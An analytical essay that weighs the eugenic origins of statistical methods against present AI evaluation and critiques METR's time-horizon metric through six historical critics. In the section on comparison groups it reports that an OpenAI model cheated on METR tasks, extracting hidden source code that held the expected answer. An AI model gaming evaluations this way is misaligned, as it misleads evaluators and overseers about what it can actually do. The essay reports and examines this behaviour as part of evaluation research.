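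The historian Bernard Norton called Fisher's paper a "stunning contribution to eugenics". Bodmer and colleagues point out that it never mentions eugenics, that its aim was to reconcile two schools of biology, and that plant and animal breeders have relied on its methods ever since. Both descriptions fit. As a student in 1911, Fisher had already said that he was studying Mendelism and biometry, the "two lines of modern research which are of particular interest in Eugenics". According to Aylward and colleagues, he explained at the time that the paper's results helped the eugenic cause because, if the environment mattered so little, only changes in who had children could permanently improve the population.

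This is probably the best example of eugenics influencing the content of a method, though it influenced only part of it. The rule that independent variances add up does not depend on anyone's politics, but the decision to leave out shared surroundings mattered a great deal and favoured a conclusion Fisher already wanted. His training may have mattered as much as his politics. J. B. S. Haldane, another founder of the mathematical theory of evolution, also supported eugenics as a student. But he had studied at Oxford, where his teachers held that every trait depends on both heredity and environment, and he insisted that nobody could know the share of each without investigating.

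### What Edwards and Bodmer defend

MacKenzie found that his theory did not work well for Fisher's purely statistical ideas, and wrote that the explanation of what was new in them "must, in general, be sought elsewhere". Edwards emphasizes this concession. Fisher published the method of choosing the values that make the data most probable while still a student, and Edwards thinks the best explanation for such achievements is that Fisher was "very, very clever". Edwards also thinks Fisher's eugenics grew out of his science, not the reverse, and cites as evidence about his choice of career that he spent his school mathematics prizes on natural history books.

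Edwards is convincing about the statistics but less so about Fisher's career, because cleverness does not explain why a mathematician chose to work on the correlation between relatives when he could have studied gases. Aylward and colleagues take a more moderate position than MacKenzie. They argue that eugenics gave Fisher a salary, a library and a patron, and so a way into science when he was an unhappy schoolteacher.

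Bodmer and his co-authors focus more on Fisher's views than on his methods. They say he worried most about the low birth rate among people he considered able, and proposed family allowances generous enough for parents to live as well as childless people in similar jobs. He wanted sterilisation to be voluntary, although the government committee he sat on would have let a parent or guardian consent for a patient not competent to do so. Bodmer and his co-authors find no evidence that Fisher supported racial discrimination.

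Their article also reports facts less favorable to Fisher. In response to a 1952 UNESCO statement on race, he maintained that human groups differ in their inborn capacity for intellectual and emotional development. In a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist involved with Nazi racial policy, he wrote that the Nazi party had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock". These facts bear on whether a university should name a building after him, but not on whether dividing variance is a sound method.

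The method's later use is better evidence. In 1945 Lionel Penrose, a doctor who opposed eugenics, took over Fisher's former chair. He used Fisher's way of dividing variance to argue his case. Some of the likeness between siblings, he wrote, must come from their shared home, so the purely genetic correlations were probably lower than the observed ones. He concluded that a slightly better environment could easily outweigh any genetic effect of differing birth rates within a generation. In the table, Penrose had moved from the first column towards the third.

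Penrose also worked on phenylketonuria, an inherited condition in which the body cannot break down a common component of protein, which then damages the brain. If all children eat an ordinary diet, genes account for all the difference between children with the condition and those without it. Yet a special diet from birth prevents most of the damage. The genetic share of the variance therefore does not measure how much a change in the environment could achieve, and eugenicists who used it that way made a mistake that did not follow from the formula.

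### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, where "genetic" refers to origin. One example is the argument that the analysis of variance is unsound because Fisher was a eugenicist. Penrose's work is a good answer to that argument. Accepting a claim because of its origin is the same mistake. Binet's wish to help schoolchildren did not make his test a measure of inborn intelligence. Similarly, a company's safety benchmark is not valid just because the company is sincerely concerned about safety.

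Origins still matter when readers have to take someone's word for something. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a pollutant is harmless. A neutral researcher would report "harmless" 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't, so her report of "harmless" raises the probability to 80%. A researcher who wants that answer might report it 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false, so his report raises the probability only to 60%.

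If a researcher also publishes his data, other people can repeat the analysis, and his motives matter less. They still matter for whatever nobody can repeat, such as which families he visited or how a teacher rated a child. Fisher's eugenics is therefore a good reason to look closely at where he had to guess, such as about the shared surroundings of siblings, but not to doubt his algebra.

Eugenics could also leave gaps in the methods available. Galton had funded research on heredity, but nobody funded research on housing or diet in the same way. Even if every formula that Pearson's staff produced was correct, later researchers could still be much better equipped to find the effects of heredity than those of damp housing.

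### The claim that AGI research descends from eugenics

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from the research institute DAIR, introduces the best-known version of this claim. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, published it in 2024 with the philosopher Émile Torres. They argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. "TESCREAL" stands for seven movements they consider closely related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

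Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises how Gebru and Torres connect eugenics to AGI. They describe a first wave of eugenics, which tried to control who had children, and a second, which hoped to improve people through genetic technology. They link the second wave to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond their present abilities, and transhumanism to the people who founded and funded AGI companies. They recommend building systems with a well-defined scope instead of AGI, because engineers can test those systems properly.

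The link between eugenics and transhumanism is solid. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a president of the Eugenics Society, and thirty years earlier he had signed its appeal to geneticists for support. But influence can weaken at every step. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats people who disagree sharply as a single movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it would cause deaths. Globaia also cautions in a summary that many people working on AI are unaware of any connection to these movements.

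Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some assumptions, for example that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. None of these assumptions is eugenic in itself. To show that eugenics still influences AGI research, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that today's developers rank people's worth by intelligence, or design systems as if they did. Huxley's career is not evidence of either. Their recommendation does not depend on the history, because a translation program is easier to test than a system that is supposed to do everything, regardless of who first wanted to build one.

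The line of descent is more direct in measurement. The first version of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers about GPT-4, took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 academics. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson had written the statement to defend IQ research during a controversy that was largely about race. The definition covers reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly, and does not mention race. Its source is a reason to check what it omits, such as practical skill or understanding other people, but is not by itself a reason to reject it. Many other AI benchmarks descend instead from contests that American government agencies ran for speech recognition systems in the 1980s.

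### Where the comparison is weak

The most important difference is that mental testers ranked people. Virginia used Carrie Buck's score to help justify sterilising her, and nothing comparable happens to a model that does badly on a benchmark. Treating the two as comparable wrongs would insult the people eugenicists harmed. The comparison here is about how people choose and interpret measurements, though AI scores can also affect people indirectly. For example, a hospital that relies on a misleading safety score may give its patients bad advice.

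AI evaluators can also do experiments that Pearson could not. He defended correlation partly by arguing that "we cannot experiment on individuals". An evaluator can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing only the dialect, and see whether the answers get worse. Goddard could not test an immigrant in English and then again in Italian without the memory of the first test affecting the second.

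This advantage is limited because developers can withdraw a model before anyone repeats a test, and retraining a leading model with one change would usually cost too much. Claims about why one company's model is safer than another's therefore often rest on comparing finished products that differ in many ways at once. Pearson was in a similar position with his families.

A third difference is that AI evaluators have no shared programme like eugenics. They include companies, governments, academics and campaigners against the companies, so one group's bias may offset another's. But people with opposite politics can also share an assumption that none of them thinks to test. Eugenics, for example, had support across the political spectrum. In 1939, 23 leading geneticists, including Haldane and other left-wing critics of the mainstream movement, signed a manifesto on how to improve the world's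 population genetically. They disagreed with Fisher about class and economics but agreed with him that this was a sensible goal.

### Mistakes that need no bad motive

In 1934 a rabbit breeder named E. C. Richardson wrote to Haldane, then president of Britain's Genetical Society. A Nazi official had defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10% "Jewish blood", and Richardson wanted the society to say publicly that inheritance does not work by percentages of blood. Haldane detested the Nazis but feared a statement would split the society. At its annual meeting, members voted ten to five against letting their committee comment on such claims in the press. Most of them probably thought they were protecting the science from politics, but they were also best able to correct the error. Designers of a safety benchmark are in a similar position when a company uses their score to call a product safe.

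Clayton sees another similarity in the technology itself. He describes most machine-learning models as sophisticated correlation engines, which do well in familiar conditions and may fail in new ones. For example, a program that classifies photographs may struggle with pictures from a different camera. He also wrote that an AI without an understanding of causality could never solve novel logic puzzles. AI models have since solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, so either he was wrong or the models have acquired some grasp of causes. The camera example still matters to evaluators, because a good score under test conditions may not carry over to different ones.

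The lesson of phenylketonuria also applies to AI models. Suppose ten models give harmful answers to between 1% and 5% of dangerous requests, and all ten had the same safety training. The training explains none of the variation between the models because it does not vary, but without it each model might give harmful answers to 60% of the requests. A researcher who looked only at the differences between the models could easily conclude that the training was unimportant.

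Edwards points out a mistake of another kind in Galton's *Hereditary Genius*. The judges' families averaged five children, so Galton reasoned that each judge must have had an average of 2½ sisters and 1½ brothers. He forgot that he had found the families through the judges, who were all men. In a family of five children, a judge's four siblings should average two sisters and two brothers. Wanting to prove that talent is inherited does not explain this mistake. Fisher later built on work by the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg to produce a general theory of how to correct for it. In the simplest case, the correction is to leave out the person through whom the family was found.

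An AI company can make the same mistake with complaints. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and staff examine five-answer conversations in which a user has reported one harmful answer. If they count all five answers, they will get a failure rate of at least 20%, because the reported answer is always included. They will get about 1% if they count only the other four, as long as harmful answers occur independently of one another.

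## Questions from the historical critics, applied to an AI capability metric

Galton deserves little blame for miscounting the judges' sisters, since he did so decades before Fisher published a general way to avoid the mistake. Pearson had less excuse for judging Jewish immigrant children without a proper comparison group, because he had criticised Keynes for the same fault.

### Three standards for judging past researchers

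We can judge researchers by today's ethics, by the ethics of their time, or by the checks their contemporaries already used.

Today's ethics is the best standard for deciding what was wrong. Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck because officials thought she should not have children, which was wrong regardless of when it happened. Institutions also find this standard hard to avoid when making decisions now. A college that keeps Fisher's name on a prize honours him in front of its present students, so it has to consult its present values. But the standard does little to show who did careful work, because most prominent people of 1910 held some opinion that most people now reject. Researchers also can't fully apply it to themselves, because they don't know what people will condemn a century from now.

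The ethics of the time is a better guide to how much to blame someone, because it takes unusual independence to reject an idea that both your teachers and your opponents accept. But it is hard to decide whose ethics to count. Critics such as Ball and Penrose also belonged to the period, as did the patients in Virginia's colony, whose opinion of sterilisation is as much a part of the ethics of the time as Justice Holmes's.

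We can apply the third standard without hindsight, because researchers such as Fisher and Pearson only had to treat their own work as they treated other people's. But it doesn't cover aims, so a well-designed study of whom to sterilise would meet it. We still need the first standard to object to such a study.

For present work, the third standard is the easiest to use. An evaluator may be unable to see what is wrong with her own values, but she can list her objections to a rival's benchmark and check whether they apply to hers. People who disagree about politics can also agree on whether she has done so. Six checks from the period apply to AI scores almost unchanged:

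1. Binet: does the name fit the task?
2. Lippmann: does the norm make sense?
3. Yule: does the formula's assumption fit the case?
4. Thomson: would another model give the same pattern?
5. Keynes: is the comparison group right?
6. Brigham: what would make the author retract?

(Binet is on the list because he used his test for a decision about a particular child, and Brigham because he withdrew his own book. The other four were criticising someone else.)

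### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents, publishes one of the best-known capability metrics, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the metric "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

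METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program marks the result. Version 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January, had 228 tasks that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

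Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes people a time *t*, the model's predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1/2 whatever the value of *β*. To get the 80% horizon, METR finds the *t* for which (*t*/*h*)^*β* = 1/4.

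OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it in 2025. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two numbers give a *β* of about 0.81 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

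The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a programmer can test the model's work in a minute and try again, a 50% chance may be good enough. Other work is not worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The formula would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, but METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, estimates that actually measuring that horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

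A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length made many of these tasks easy or impossible for it.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

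### One model, several horizons

Most of the checks described here concern version 1.1. In March, METR (2026) tested how much the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, depended on choices in the analysis.

| Choice | Opus 4.6's horizon |
| --- | --- |
| METR's standard method, 50% success | 12 hours |
| The same *β* for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
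| Using only the private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, and allowing for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| METR's standard method, 80% success | about 1 hour 10 minutes |

The second row deserves particular attention because METR found that a shared *β* predicted results on unseen tasks better than any alternative it tried, including the standard method. The correction for errors in the human times is much less certain. METR thought the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

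METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few of the public ones, which involve making machine-learning code faster or better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the model is generally good at this kind of work, so the drop to 7 hours may only show how much a few tasks can affect the result.

All the 50% figures fall within METR's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. METR is honest about its uncertainty, but the interval is very wide. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that even the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. METR answers that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise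 than the separate intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different strong models. It also says it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead.

Changing the tasks also changes the measured horizons. The move to version 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Together, shifts like these shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

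### Binet: the name

GPT-5's two-hour "time horizon" means that it can complete about half of the self-contained software tasks that take an outside professional two hours. Despite the name, METR says the metric is not the length of time a model can work on its own, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that AI can do two hours of human work, because most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can mark.

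METR's results vary widely with the type of task. When it applied its method to using a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

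Other organisations have found similar gaps. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, METR-style horizon estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's.

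Naam's ratios are weaker evidence against METR than his title implies. He compares the companies' figures with extrapolations that start from a different index, not with horizons METR measured, and the companies' tasks may be harder for reasons other than length. The ratios are still a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast for ordinary office work. METR defines its metric clearly but gives it too broad a name, and "software task horizon" would be more accurate.

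### Lippmann: the human norm

Lippmann objected that the average adult could not be below average. The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience, most went to one of the world's top 100 universities, and they are not meant to represent the average adult. Like new employees, they don't know the code when they start a task. Someone who had worked on the same program for years might need half an hour for a "two-hour" task, and METR says that engineers at the leading AI companies would also be faster. Romero and colleagues call METR's human sample very specific and, like any other, biased. This is true but not a serious problem, because METR says who the people are, and a manager thinking of hiring a contractor would want roughly this comparison.

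The norm is much weaker for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could be a 4-hour task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version.

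These errors probably make the strongest models' horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest listed times will tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated. The tallest parents in Galton's table had children shorter than themselves for the same reason. The norm is reasonable for tasks of up to a few hours, but for the longer tasks that the newest models now work on, it consists mostly of expert opinion.

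### Yule: the curve

METR's formula assumes that doubling a task's length always has the same effect on a model's odds of success. Yule tested Pearson's assumption about eye colour by dividing the same data in different places. Nguyen and Fithian similarly tested METR's assumption with version 1.1, using a curve whose shape could change to fit the data.

On the flexible curve for the 26 AI systems they studied, difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version with a shared *β* on all 12 of their measures.

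Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that we can't say AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, and that no such scale exists for capability. He is right about capability, but "the horizon in hours doubled" can be true without such a scale, provided nobody takes it to mean that the model became twice as able.

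Fitting a logistic curve can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

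Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the opposite problem. It passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down. *How to game the METR plot* gives this as an example of a bad fit.

METR keeps the simple curve because readers can understand it and because there are too few tasks to estimate many more parameters. These are decent reasons when the chart is used to show change over several years, but they don't justify quoting one model's horizon to the nearest minute.

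### Thomson: other explanations

Thomson would have asked whether something other than improving capability could produce the same steady rise under METR's method. The method easily passes one version of this test, because METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the formula can't have created the trend. Large errors in the human times would also change the trend little. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed those times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

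Halving the latest horizon estimate makes little difference to the pace of growth. Between March 2023 and February 2026, the longest horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, the estimate for Opus 4.6. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or roughly one every 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 6 hours, there were 6.7 doublings, or roughly one every 5.2 months.

It is less clear what the horizons measure. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a general ability score for each AI system, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled the scores, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. METR's 12 hours may therefore be closer to a general score on these tasks, expressed in hours, than to a task length at which the model starts to fail.

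METR's tests also don't settle why long tasks are harder for models. One of its alternative curves, taken from survival analysis, assumes that a model can fail at any point during a task. This curve predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve. Long tasks might be hard because they give the model more chances to make a mistake, or because they are more likely to include a step it can't do at all. A developer would address the first problem by making the model more reliable and the second by giving it new skills.

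These differences matter most for forecasts. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But small departures from that curve add up over time. According to METR's January note, changing one assumption in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, about how quickly growth accelerates, can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. The measure is good evidence that horizons have grown very fast, but much weaker evidence of when they will reach a year.

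### Keynes: the comparison group

METR's measure does worst on this question. A model's failures count against it, but METR leaves out people's failures when it calculates how long a task takes. Suppose two of four professionals finish a task in 2 hours and the other two are still stuck after 8. METR records it as a 2-hour task, although half the people could not do it in a working day. Elderton and Pearson's data had a similar gap, because they measured only the drinkers' children who had survived to go to school.

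METR says people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. That is plausible for paid contractors, but it can't be true of every failure. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. Most of METR's own checks on Opus 4.6 lowered the model's horizon, so the two kinds of error partly offset each other, though nobody knows by how much.

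ErnestScribbler raises another possibility, very close to Keynes's objection about drinkers and sober men. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks look shorter than they would if the same people had done every task. Unlike most other errors, this one could change the doubling time. He could not test it and asked METR for the data.

The models and the people also have to follow the same rules. In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR said the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it had not done, but counting them as failures may miss tasks it could have done without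 cheating.

A laboratory that wants to know how much AI speeds up its research needs to compare people who have different help, rather than compare people with models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial that randomly assigned researchers either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each researcher had eight hours to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. Random assignment is the best answer to Keynes's criticism, because it makes the two groups alike on average even in ways that nobody has measured. But the pilot covered a single task and compared only the two models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

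### Brigham: what would change METR's mind

METR does best here. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and then published an account of the mistake and other choices that might be wrong. It shares its analysis code and data, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian to improve on its method. By May it was warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

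Its staff also revise their predictions in public. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 already at 12 hours, she wrote that her forecast was much too conservative, but added that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

But these are corrections to the figures, whereas Brigham withdrew his conclusion. The January note is the closest thing to a statement of what METR would defend. Its author stands by the long-run rate of growth but not the exact horizon of any particular model. METR's methods page doesn't name a result that would lead METR to give up the measure.

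METR found a possible example of such a result when it tried the method on questions about videos. The time people needed hardly predicted whether models succeeded, and METR doubted that a time horizon made sense there. For the new, longer software tasks, METR could state in advance how weak that relationship would have to be for it to stop reporting a horizon. It would also need to be free to publish the result. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, a condition METR disclosed at the top of the page.
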